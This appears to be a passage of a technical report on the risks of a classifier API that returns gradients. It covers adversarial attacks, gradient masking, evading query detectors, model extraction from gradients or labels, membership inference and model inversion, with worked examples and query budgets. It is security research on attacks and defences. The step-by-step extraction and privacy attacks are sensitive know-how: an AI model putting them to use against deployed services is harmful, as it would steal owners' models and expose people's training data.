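Randomness is easier to deal with from outside. The standard remedy is to average the gradients from many runs, which a caller can do by repeating a query. Suppose the wrapper adds either 0.3 or −0.3 to x₂ at random before running the example network. At (1, 0.6), the margin's slopes will be (7, −4) in some replies and (4, 2) in others, which imply opposite directions for moving x₂. Their average is (5.5, −1), so the attacker should lower x₁ and raise x₂. Averaging works even if the attacker knows nothing about the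 random component, provided that the server makes a fresh random choice for each query.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) show how much a careful reader can do with a full description of a defence. They read the papers and source code for thirteen published defences, guessed where each might be weak and built an attack for that weakness. Almost all the defences had already survived attacks that their designers had tailored to them. The new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended classifier. The researchers needed no new technical tools, but no single attack would have worked on every defence, and they conclude that nobody can automate this kind of evaluation.

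One of the thirteen defenses replaced ReLU with a rule that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input changes which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger step. A caller who saw only the replies might notice the jumps without guessing their cause.

Some of these attacks would be impossible through the package because it doesn't return hidden values. For example, to get past defences that try to detect altered images, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes made an image whose values in a hidden layer matched those of a natural image from another class. Callers can still run attacks that use only scores or labels, which Tramèr and colleagues found sometimes worked better than gradient attacks when a loss was hard to differentiate. Hiding the structure therefore rules out some of an expert's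 attacks and makes it harder to choose among the rest.

### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack shows that a classifier is vulnerable, but a claim that it is robust covers every possible attack. Evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The measured figure is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might fool the classifier on more inputs.

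Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of those completely and one partially. On a collection of small colour photographs, their attack reduced accuracy to 5% for one defence and 9% for another. The best result on that collection was 47%, from adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data and doesn't mask gradients.

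An attack can also fail because its software is faulty. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the attacks they tested, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Many implementations also return the last image they tried instead of the best one. A failed attack on a package of unknown structure could therefore mean that the classifier is robust, that its gradients are masked or that the attack has a bug. The failure is weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluator can rule out the other two explanations.

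The organisers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, deal with masking by restricting what people may submit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions:

| Condition | Reason | What a caller of the package could check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are generally not zero | Gradient attacks fail without them, and replacements are hard to standardise | Request gradients at many inputs |
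| The same input always gives the same output | Averaging over random runs does not always give a strong enough attack | Repeat queries, although noise that depends only on the input would pass |
| No optimisation loop while the classifier runs | Gradients through the loop are very difficult or expensive to compute | Very little, apart from slow replies |

The organisers accept that these rules exclude some defences that may be sound, since randomness can improve robustness. They prefer a reliable score to an open competition and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a standard way to test the excluded models.

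The organisers test each admitted model with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the last, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The software also flags results that look unreliable, and the organisers invite outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular model. In the 2021 edition, the leading classifier of small colour photographs had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest attack on record. This close agreement suggests that the restrictions make standard attacks more trustworthy, although the evidence comes from one model, whose designers supplied the lower figure.

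If the package offered logits and backward calls, an evaluator could run all four attacks through it. The result would deserve less confidence than a RobustBench score, but the owner could narrow the difference by confirming in writing that the classifier meets the three conditions.

### Watching for suspicious queries

The owner may not have a robust classifier to serve. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still works in tests but scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and gives little protection against kinds of change that the training didn't include. Other defences have mathematical guarantees, but these typically cover only changes smaller than those a person would overlook.

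Some owners try to make the replies less useful instead. *Random Logit Scaling* defends against attacks that use scores. It multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number, which doesn't change the label but confuses someone comparing the scores of two similar images. This would do little to protect a package that returns gradients, because a backward call with v = (−1, 1) would return (−7, 4) multiplied by the random number, and the signs would stay the same.

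The owner can also search the query log for the runs of near-identical images that most score and label attacks leave. The detection system Blacklight computes a fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match. When Liu and colleagues tested it with its official settings, it caught five earlier label-only attacks every time and a sixth in 95% of cases, after 2 to 11 queries on average. Their own attack had a detection rate of 0% and fooled the classifier on 43% of images within 100 queries. The attackers ran this test themselves on one classifier, and other detectors might do better, but a lack of alarms doesn't prove that nobody is attacking.

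An attacker with gradient access gives a detector even less to find. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient at the original image, and that request looks the same as a customer's request for a saliency map. The attacker's next query may be the altered image. PGD requires more queries on similar images, but a benchmark organiser running PGD with the owner's permission sends the same kind of queries, so the detector has to know which accounts are allowed to do this. The owner could limit all other accounts to the few gradient calls that an explanation requires, though even one may be enough for an attack.

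## Copying the model through its gradients

Some attackers want to copy the classifier more than they want to make it mislabel an input. They have to learn how it behaves on every input that matters, so one gradient is rarely enough, but for simple networks a few gradients describe the whole function.

### Linear and two-layer networks

In a linear classifier, z = Wx + b, the gradient of logit k is row k of W for every input. If the classifier sorts 28 × 28 digit images into ten classes, ten backward calls return all 7,840 weights. Subtracting Wx from the logits for any image then gives b. With logits alone, copying the model takes 785 queries: one for an all-zero image, which returns b, and one for each pixel.

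A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and the algorithm that Milli and colleagues designed copies it by finding where the pieces meet. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of h units and a single output:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Aᵢ is the vector of input weights of unit i, and wᵢ is its output weight. Each unit that is on adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient, so the gradient stays constant until a unit switches. It then jumps by wᵢAᵢ if the unit switches on, or by −wᵢAᵢ if it switches off.

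The attacker finds these jumps by binary search along a random line. In the example network, the gradient of logit 1 is (3, −1) at (1, 1) and (2, 1) at (1, −0.2), so a unit switches between these points. At the midpoint, (1, 0.4), the gradient is (2, 1), so the switch lies between there and (1, 1). At (1, 0.7) it is (3, −1), so the switch lies between (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.7). After 20 halvings, the remaining interval is about a millionth of its original length and probably contains only one switch. The gradients at its two ends differ by (1, −2), up to sign. The attacker then moves along the line to the next switch. Each unit's boundary is a flat surface that extends across the whole input space, so a long enough line crosses every boundary that it isn't parallel to.

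A jump doesn't show on which side of the boundary the unit is on. Milli and colleagues settle this with 2h function values. The two jumps in the example give the expressions u = x₁ − 2x₂ and v = 2x₁ + x₂, so logit 1 must have the form

s₁ max(u, 0) + s₂ max(v, 0) + s₃ max(−u, 0) + s₄ max(−v, 0)

where each s is 1, 0 or −1. At (1, 1), u is −1, v is 3 and the logit is 2, so 3s₂ + s₃ = 2. At (1, 2), u is −3, v is 4 and the logit is 1, so 4s₂ + 3s₃ = 1. The solution is s₂ = 1 and s₃ = −1. The logit is zero at (−1, −1) and (−1, −2), which makes s₁ and s₄ zero.

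For the example network, gradients at three points are enough even without function values:

| Input | Gradient of logit 1 | Gradient of logit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, −1) | (−4, 3) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, −2) | (−2, 4) |

Subtracting the second and third gradients of logit 1 from the first gives jumps of (1, −2) and (2, 1), one per hidden unit. The gradient at (1, 1) must be the sum of the jumps for the units that are on there. Neither jump equals (3, −1) by itself, but their sum does, so both units are on. One unit therefore adds 2x₁ + x₂ on the side of its boundary that contains (1, 1), and the other adds x₁ − 2x₂ on its own side. Each contribution has to reach zero at the boundary, because the logit doesn't jump there. This fixes the whole function:

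z₁ = max(2x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ + 2x₂, 0)

The same steps for logit 2 give jumps of (−2, 4) and (−2, −1), and therefore

z₂ = −max(2x₁ + x₂, 0) + 2 max(−x₁ + 2x₂, 0)

The attacker has now reproduced a network with eight weights using six backward calls. The copy also matches the original at points the attacker never queried. At (2, 3), for example, both return the logits (3, 1).

Milli and colleagues prove that their algorithm works if the rows of A have length 1, no two rows lie along the same line, and the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. One can rewrite any network to meet the first two conditions by rescaling the rows and merging units that share a direction, but the third rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. The proof also assumes that the replies are exact and that the model accepts any input.

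The algorithm recovers the function exactly with probability 1 − δ in O(h log(h/δ)) queries. This number grows roughly in proportion to h and doesn't depend on d, the number of inputs. The network has dh + h weights and each reply contains about d numbers, so no method could use far fewer than h queries. An attacker who gets only function values needs at least on the order of dh queries. Each of these queries returns a number, although some accounts call them "label queries". A caller who receives only class names gets much less information.

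### Experiments on trained networks

The proof covers one hidden layer, and Milli and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question. In deeper networks, the boundaries of later units bend wherever an earlier unit switches. For these networks they use a simpler method, which trains a surrogate f̂ to match both the outputs and the gradients of the target f. It minimises

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λℓ(x)

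where ℓ is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs and λ sets the balance. For comparison, they trained the same surrogate on outputs alone. The targets had learned from 50,000 MNIST digits or from 40,000 images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker had 10,000 other images without labels. In the main experiments, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

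| Target | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MNIST | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 10, for 95% accuracy | 1,000 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | About a tenth as many, for 75% accuracy | Ten times as many |

A single query was enough to copy the ten-class linear model, so each query probably returned the gradients of all ten outputs. Someone using the package would need ten backward calls to get the same information.

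Guessing the wrong architecture reduced the benefit in some cases. Gradients still saved a factor of ten when a VGG11 surrogate copied ResNet-18, but they helped very little when a ResNet-18 surrogate copied VGG11. A surrogate more complex than its target usually did better than a simpler one, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture should probably choose a complex surrogate.

Gradients were even more useful when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise. A surrogate of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy with ten gradient queries, compared with 71% with 10,000 output queries. Accuracy here is the share of digits the surrogate classifies correctly. Its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the target, may differ, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

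*MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) studies an attacker who has no images. The attacker trains a generator network to produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs on them. To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with the image, which depends partly on the target's gradient. Truong and colleagues estimate that gradient from two outputs, whereas MEGEX uses the gradients that an explanation service returns. If the disagreement is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' logits, one backward call with a vector of 1s and −1s gives the target's part of the disagreement's gradient exactly.

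Oksuz and colleagues report that the MEGEX surrogate reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while the version without gradients needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%.

The eightfold reduction in queries may overstate the benefit of gradients, because the comparison used a reproduction of the earlier attack. Truong and colleagues reported 88.1% after 20 million queries and reached 85% after about 10 million in one run. Compared with that run, MEGEX would reduce queries by a factor of four at most. Attacks without gradients have also improved since. *DisGUIDE* trains two surrogates and steers the generator towards images on which they disagree. This raised final accuracy by up to 3.42% on CIFAR-10 and 18.48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

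In a cleaner comparison, described by Oksuz and colleagues, Yan and others kept the attack fixed and changed only what the target returned. They trained surrogates to match predictions with or without explanations. The explanations added 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. A surrogate of a digit classifier is already accurate without them, so it has less room to improve.

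These results don't show how easily someone could copy a large current model, because the targets were small by present standards and sorted small images into at most 100 classes. The saving from gradients shrank from about a thousandfold for a linear model to tenfold for ResNet-18, but too few networks were tested to tell whether it would keep shrinking. Oksuz and colleagues find little mature evidence about text or language-model interfaces.

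Counting the numbers returned gives only a lower limit on the calls an attacker needs. A classifier that takes 224 × 224 colour images returns 150,528 numbers per backward call, so an attacker would need at least 6,600 calls to determine a billion independent weights. MEGEX used hundreds of times as many to make an imperfect copy of a much smaller network. But an attacker may not need the weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that imitated the performance of the language model GPT-3.5 with few resources, even though GPT-3.5's interface returned no gradients.

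### Copying without gradient calls

Switching off gradient calls but still returning logits slows copying without preventing it. Callers can still estimate gradients by making small changes to the input. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and changes one patch at a time. With 100 patches, a rough gradient takes 101 queries, compared with 150,529 when each pixel value is changed separately. The method then filters out extreme values and trains the surrogate on the cleaned estimates. Changing whole patches also makes the queries look less like the pixel-level changes that some detectors catch.

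An attacker with suitable images may not need gradients. Truong and colleagues copied a 95.5% accurate CIFAR-10 classifier by sending it photographs from CIFAR-100, and the copy reached 93.5% accuracy. The best copy reached only 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. Switching off gradients therefore protects best against attackers who can't get images like the ones the classifier was trained on.

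Cryptographers have tried to recover a model's weights by treating them as a secret key and choosing queries that expose them, much as they would attack a cipher that alternates linear and nonlinear steps. When the target returns logits, the attacker looks for the points where units turn on or off, as Milli and colleagues did, but has to measure each slope from several outputs. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), early attacks recovered networks of up to 100,480 parameters with one hidden layer, but only up to 4,020 with two or three. The slow step was working out on which side of its boundary each unit was active. Shen and colleagues have since recovered a network with two hidden layers and about 55,000 parameters.

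An attacker learns much less about the hidden units from labels. In the example network, the margin between the logits is 2 max(2x₁ + x₂, 0) − 3 max(−x₁ + 2x₂, 0). Wherever at least one unit is on, the label is class 1 if 7x₁ is greater than 4x₂ and class 2 if it is smaller, so a linear classifier with weights 7 and −4 gives the same labels there. Where both units are off, the logits are both zero and the label depends only on how the server breaks ties. An attacker who wants only to reproduce the labels can therefore copy this network without discovering most of its structure.

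In networks with constant terms, the boundary between two labels can bend in many places. Each bend occurs where a hidden unit switches on or off, so an attacker who collects enough bends can work out the unit's weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent network from labels, and reported that extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core. But *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) states that this attack takes exponential time and was demonstrated on at most four hidden units. Both descriptions can be true, because four units with 25,000 inputs each have 100,000 weights in total.

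The second paper claims that its attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this. If a unit is almost always on, the attacker may never see it switch off, and one such unit can stop the attack. Finding an input that switches the unit off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ito et al. propose recovering the unit's weights from the units in the next layer instead.

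A year later, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Their main advance was a more efficient way to find the side where a unit is switched on. The direction perpendicular to the label boundary includes a contribution from the unit's own weights only on that side, so the angle between this direction and the weights varies more from bend to bend there. About 50 bends per unit were usually enough, and the attacker had already collected them for an earlier step. The previous method needed 100 to 1,000 bends and a long search from each one.

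In a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the new method identified the correct side for 506 of 510 units in the second to fifth layers. The complete attack has so far worked on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so agreement on real images may differ. The attacker also knew the architecture and could send any input, and the target ran in high-precision arithmetic. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports a different improvement to the step that identifies each unit's side, so the complete attack may soon work on larger networks.

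### A worked query budget

Suppose the owner allows each account 1,000 calls a month and counts forward and backward calls alike. The classifier has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units, ten classes and no constant terms. It meets the assumptions of Milli and colleagues, and 20 halvings isolate each unit.

The attacker sends the same random v with each backward call so that a jump in any logit shows up. The search takes 20 × 100 = 2,000 calls. Another 200 logit queries determine the signs and the output weights for all ten classes, for a total of 2,200.

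With logits alone, the attacker needs two queries at each midpoint to measure the slope along the line, or 4,000 for the whole search. Measuring the full gradient takes 785 queries in each of the 101 regions the line passes through, or about 79,300 in all. This copy therefore takes about 83,300 queries without gradient calls, 38 times as many as with them.

| Target | Attack | Calls | Monthly allowances used |
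|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 784 inputs, ten classes | Backward calls and one logit query | 11 | 0.011 |
| One hidden layer of 100 units | Backward calls | 2,200 | 2.2 |
| One hidden layer of 100 units | Logits only | 83,300 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | MEGEX, to 81.13% accuracy | 2.5 million | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Truong and colleagues, to 85% accuracy | 10 million | 10,000 |

This limit does not protect the linear classifier, and it delays copying the two-layer one by only a few months. It would make MEGEX impractical for someone with one account, but with 100 accounts the attack would take 25 months and cost about $6,000 at the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries. Oksuz and colleagues warn that attackers can spread queries over several identities, and that an attack which needs few queries may look like normal use.

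A limit on gradient calls that is low enough to hinder copying also blocks some honest callers. A customer who wants a saliency map needs only one backward call, but a benchmark organiser who runs 40 steps of PGD on 10,000 images needs 400,000 gradient calls, far more than it takes to copy the two-layer network. The owner has to exempt the organiser from the limit and rely on a contract to prevent copying.

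The owner can also monitor queries, which Zhao and colleagues list among the protections available to providers, though checking every query is expensive for a large service. *SAME* (2024) scores each query by how accurately another model can reconstruct it, since unfamiliar images tend to be reconstructed poorly. In one demonstration, it separates ordinary MNIST digits from an attacker's digits taken from a different collection. Such a detector should work best against generated images like those of MEGEX, and worst against images that resemble the customers' own.

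Rejecting inputs outside the allowed range offers limited protection against copying. It prevents the attacker from searching far outside normal images, where some units switch. But a unit that never switches within the range contributes either a linear term or nothing there, so the attacker can match the model's answers on every accepted input without recovering that unit separately.

### Rounding, noise and smoothing

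The server could also round its replies, which hinders attackers who have only logits the most. If the example server rounds logits to one decimal place, it still returns 2.0 for logit 1 when x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01, so the measured slope is zero. Raising x₁ to 1.1 gives 2.3 and the correct slope of 3, but in a large network a step that big may cross several boundaries. Rounding logits should therefore hinder attacks that recover weights from small differences between outputs. It doesn't affect label-only attacks if the server chooses the label before rounding.

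A caller can undo simple rounding of the replies to backward calls. For v = (−0.0474, 0.0474) at (1, 1), the exact reply is about (−0.332, 0.190), and a server that rounds to one decimal place returns (−0.3, 0.2). If the caller multiplies v by 100, the server returns (−33.2, 19.0), and dividing by 100 gives (−0.332, 0.190). The server could instead round to a fixed number of significant figures, which removes most of the benefit of scaling. The caller could still send many different vectors and average out the rounding errors.

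Random noise has a similar weakness, because an attacker can average it out. Suppose the server adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry of a gradient. A jump of (1, −2) is then hard to detect from a single reply, but averaging 100 replies reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. If the attacker averages 100 replies at every step, the 2,000-call search takes 200,000 calls. Noise can therefore make a query limit more effective, but it also gives all other users worse gradients.

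An owner might try to prevent averaging by adding the same noise whenever a caller repeats an input. The caller can get round this by querying nearby inputs, such as (1, 1) and (1.001, 1), and averaging the results, because the true gradient stays the same until a unit switches. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which small, deliberate changes to explanations lowered a surrogate's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. The explanations were not raw gradients, but the small effect is a reason to test any such defence before relying on it.

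SmoothGrad produces cleaner saliency maps by averaging the gradients at several noisy copies of an input. Milli and colleagues tested it with ten copies per query and found practically no loss in the attacker's results. The example network shows one reason. If the server averages the gradients at x₂ + 0.3 and x₂ − 0.3, the gradient of logit 1 at (1, 0.6) becomes (2.5, 0), halfway between its values on either side of the switch. But the server still returns (3, −1) at (1, 1) and (2, 1) at (1, 0), so the attacker gets the same jump by comparing points further apart. In a large network, the regions where averaging mixes the gradients would overlap, making the units harder to separate.

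Smoothing the gradients may protect classifiers with harder tasks. Oksuz and colleagues report that the MEGEX attack could use SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on pictures of clothing and house numbers, but was less effective with them on CIFAR-10. Miura and colleagues likewise found that the attack needs more accurate gradients as the classification task gets harder.

Integrated Gradients gives the example network no protection. With (0, 0) as the reference input, the gradient is the same along the line to (1, 1), so the average is (3, −1). The method multiplies each entry by the change in that input, which is 1, so it returns the raw gradient. At other inputs, the attacker can recover the gradient by dividing each entry by its input value, as long as none is zero. The same holds for any ReLU network without constant terms if the reference input is zero.

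Smoothing also fails if the same account can make ordinary backward calls, because the caller can request the raw gradients. An owner who wants to use smoothing would have to give customers a separate call that returns only finished saliency maps, and restrict backward calls to accounts that need them.

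## Learning about the training data from the outputs

Even a caller who cannot copy the classifier may learn something about the people whose records trained it. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a network's confidence is usually higher on those records than on new ones. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record looks for signs of this higher confidence to infer whether the record was used in training.

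Suppose the example network's training data includes the record (1, 1) but not (0.8, 1.3). The logits are (2, −1) for the first record and (1.1, 0.7) for the second, so both get label 1, but the network's confidence is much higher for the first. The table shows how this difference appears at each access level.

| What the caller measures | At (1, 1) | At (0.8, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class boundary, from labels | 0.372 | 0.050 |
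| Probability of class 1 | 0.953 | 0.599 |
| Length of the loss gradient for label 1 | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| Length of the gradient of class 1's probability | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Length of the gradient of logit 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

### Labels and scores

The simplest attack guesses that any record the classifier labels wrongly was not in the training set. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack. If half of the candidate records are members, its accuracy is

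1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

An attacker can guess that a record was in the training data if the classifier labels it correctly, and that it wasn't if the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier is right on 98% of its training records and 52% of new ones, the attacker's guesses are 73% accurate on an equal mix of the two. The attacker needs only the returned label and the record's correct label.

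To improve on this, the attacker can measure how much a record has to change before its label does. A label-only evasion attack does this by finding a nearby point on the decision boundary. Another method, which takes less work, adds random noise to the record and counts how many noisy copies keep the label. For images, the attacker can also try small shifts and rotations. In a two-class linear classifier with confidence p, the distance to the boundary is ln(p/(1 − p)) divided by the length of the weight vector, so it carries the same information as p. The example network behaves this way near both records.

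Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that, on images, an attack that measured boundary distance worked at least as well as one that used the full list of probabilities. On other kinds of data, an attack that made random changes to the input and used 10,000 queries came within four percentage points of the probability-based attack. Their networks had small training sets and overfitted heavily, performing much better on training records than on new ones. All the attacks weakened as the training set grew.

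A caller who receives probabilities can test whether an example was in the training data with just one query, because the reply includes the model's confidence. Some defences therefore alter the probabilities without changing the label. One of them, MemGuard, left attacks that use only the label almost as accurate as before.

### What gradients reveal

With two classes, the loss gradient for label 1 is (1 − p) times the difference between the two rows of the Jacobian. That difference is (−7, 4) at both records, and its length is about 8.06. At (1, 1), 1 − p is 0.047, so the gradient's length is 0.38. At (0.8, 1.3), 1 − p is 0.401, so the length is 3.2. A short loss gradient therefore suggests a confident prediction, and possibly a training record.

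The gradient of a logit doesn't contain p, and here it is (3, −1) at both records. In a larger network, the rows of the Jacobian also vary between inputs, which can hide the effect of p or add another sign of membership.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested an attack that uses gradients of the model's output probabilities, not of its loss. The attack computes the variance of the gradient's entries and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold. Their variance formula adds up the squared differences from the mean, which gives 0.12 for the gradient of class 1's probability at (1, 1) and 3.5 at (0.8, 1.3). The attacker can choose the threshold by training shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target trained on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, and so can easily find the best threshold for it.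 With three shadow models, the attack was nearly as accurate as with the best possible threshold.

They attacked networks trained on six datasets, and half of the candidates were members. The values in the gap-attack column below come from applying the formula above to their reported accuracies.

| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack | Attack on gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
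| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | Successful |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | 73% | Successful |
| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 29% | 84% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 53% | 70% | Ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 64% | 61% | 51.5% | No better than guessing |
| Adult (census records) | 85% | 85% | 50% | No better than guessing |

The attack failed on the last two collections probably because those networks hardly overfitted. It failed on images even though the CIFAR-100 network overfitted more than any other, because gradient variance differs so much between photographs that a single threshold couldn't separate members from non-members. An owner who tested only this attack might conclude that the CIFAR-100 network was safe, although an attacker using only its labels would reach 84% accuracy.

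Shokri and colleagues also combined the gradient with the prediction and the loss, but did no better than with the strongest of the three alone. They found no evidence that the gradient helped an attacker who already had the loss. The example network suggests the same, since the length of its loss gradient at either record can be calculated directly from p. Gradients are most useful for this attack when a service returns them but not its scores.

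### Why false accusations matter

Later researchers changed both the attacks and the measure of success. Average accuracy treats all guesses alike, but an attacker may need only a few reliable ones. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, half of whom were in the training set. An attack that is 75% accurate, with equal error rates for members and non-members, flags 3,750 members and 1,250 non-members, so a quarter of its flags are wrong. Another attack flags only 3% of members and 0.1% of non-members, which is 150 members and 5 non-members, so about 97% of its flags are right. Its overall accuracy is only about 51%, because it classifies nearly everyone as a non-member.

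This is why researchers now report the true-positive rate (the share of members found) at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Random guessing at that rate would find 0.1% of members. The share of flagged people who are members still depends on how common members are among the candidates. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the second attack wrongly flags about 10 people for every 3 members it finds.

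By this measure, the gradient-variance attack adds almost nothing on images. Liu, Wu and colleagues reran it in *Please Tell Me More* with the model's outputs as extra evidence, and it found 0.1% to 0.6% of members, depending on the dataset and the type of explanation. An older attack that used only the outputs found 0.1% to 0.5%.

A single threshold works badly because some records are easy for any model. A clear photograph of a ship may produce a small gradient whether or not the model trained on it. In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) therefore make a separate comparison for each record. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, measures the distribution of the explanation's variance in each group, and then checks which group the target model's explanation fits better.

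The tests used image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. For CIFAR-10, with explanations that multiply each input value by its gradient, the new attack found 2.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.12% for the single threshold. The AUC, which is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, rose only from 0.56 to 0.61. Someone looking only at the AUC could have missed the twentyfold increase in members that the attacker could identify reliably.

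Huang and colleagues' published algorithm trains half of the shadow models on the record together with its true label, although they say the attack doesn't require that label. An attacker without the label would have to guess it, perhaps from the target model's prediction. The attack also trains new models for every record, so running it on a large scale takes a lot of compute.

Liu, Wu and colleagues use the explanation to rank pixels by importance. Their attacker replaces more and more of the pixels with a blend of their neighbours, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and records how the model's confidence changes. Confidence generally falls more for members than for non-members when the important pixels are replaced. This can be consistent with the finding that members are harder to push across a boundary, because confidence starts higher for members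 and can fall further, and because erasing an object is a much larger change than adding slight noise.

Oksuz and colleagues report that across seven kinds of explanation this attack had an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 on CIFAR-100 and found 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They caution against crediting all of this to the explanations, because a version that changed segments of the image without using any explanation also did much better than older attacks. Part of the improvement therefore comes from sending many altered copies of each record, which a caller with scores can do without gradients.

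Averages can also hide the higher risk that some people face. Oksuz and colleagues note that outliers and records that are hard for a model to classify tend to leak more. They describe an attack that targets only such records, which makes its guesses more reliable but applies them to fewer people.

### Reconstructing an input

In model inversion, the attacker usually chooses a class and searches for an input that the classifier assigns to that class with high confidence. The attacker doesn't need a record to start from. If each class is one person, as in face recognition, the result may resemble that person. It may also mix features typical of the class without matching any training record.

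Each step of the search follows an input gradient. In the example network, a backward call at (1, 1) with v = (1, −1) returns (7, −4), the direction that raises the margin of class 1 fastest. Adding a tenth of this gradient to the input gives (1.7, 0.6) and raises the margin from 3 to 8. The attacker can continue indefinitely because the margin has no upper limit. In an image classifier, the same search often ends in an image that looks like noise but that the classifier labels confidently.

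To avoid this, the attacker searches only among the outputs of a generator, a network trained on public images to produce realistic ones. Suppose the generator turns a number t into the input (t, t²). At t = 1 it produces (1, 1), and the two coordinates change at rates of 1 and 2 as t rises. Combining these rates with the server's reply, (7, −4), gives the margin's rate of change, 7·1 − 4·2 = −1, so lowering t raises the margin. The search stops at t = 0.875, where the input is about (0.875, 0.766) and the margin is 3.06.

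The attacker has the generator and can compute its gradients locally, so the classifier has to supply only the gradient with respect to its input. Such an inversion attack may be called "white-box", but it can run against the black box without the weights if its objective depends only on the classifier's outputs. An attack that tries to match hidden-layer values can't, because the black box doesn't return them.

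Withholding gradients is less effective at protecting training data than at preventing other attacks. A caller with logits can estimate gradients by nudging an image generator's inputs instead of the image's pixels. If the generator takes 100 numbers, each estimate needs 101 queries instead of about 150,000.

Some attacks reconstruct the input that a customer sent, which may never have been in the training set. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied this risk for images. Oksuz and colleagues explain that the attacker obtains someone else's prediction and explanation and feeds them to a network trained to reconstruct images from such pairs. Saliency maps help because they preserve the layout of the original image. The attack improved when the attacker had maps for several classes.

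In the example network, a stolen reply can be enough to recover the input exactly. Suppose the reply contains the logits (1.1, 0.7) and both rows of the Jacobian, (3, −1) and (−4, 3). Since this network has no constant terms, the input must satisfy 3x₁ − x₂ = 1.1 and −4x₁ + 3x₂ = 0.7, which gives (0.8, 1.3). A photograph has far more values than a classifier has classes, so the equations would only narrow the possible inputs.

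The danger is greater for tables of personal data, which have fewer values per record. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that estimated customers' private inputs from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. In another study, researchers inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received those attributes, because other inputs were correlated with them. An owner who stores gradient replies should therefore protect them as carefully as the inputs.

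### Reconstructing training records from parameter gradients

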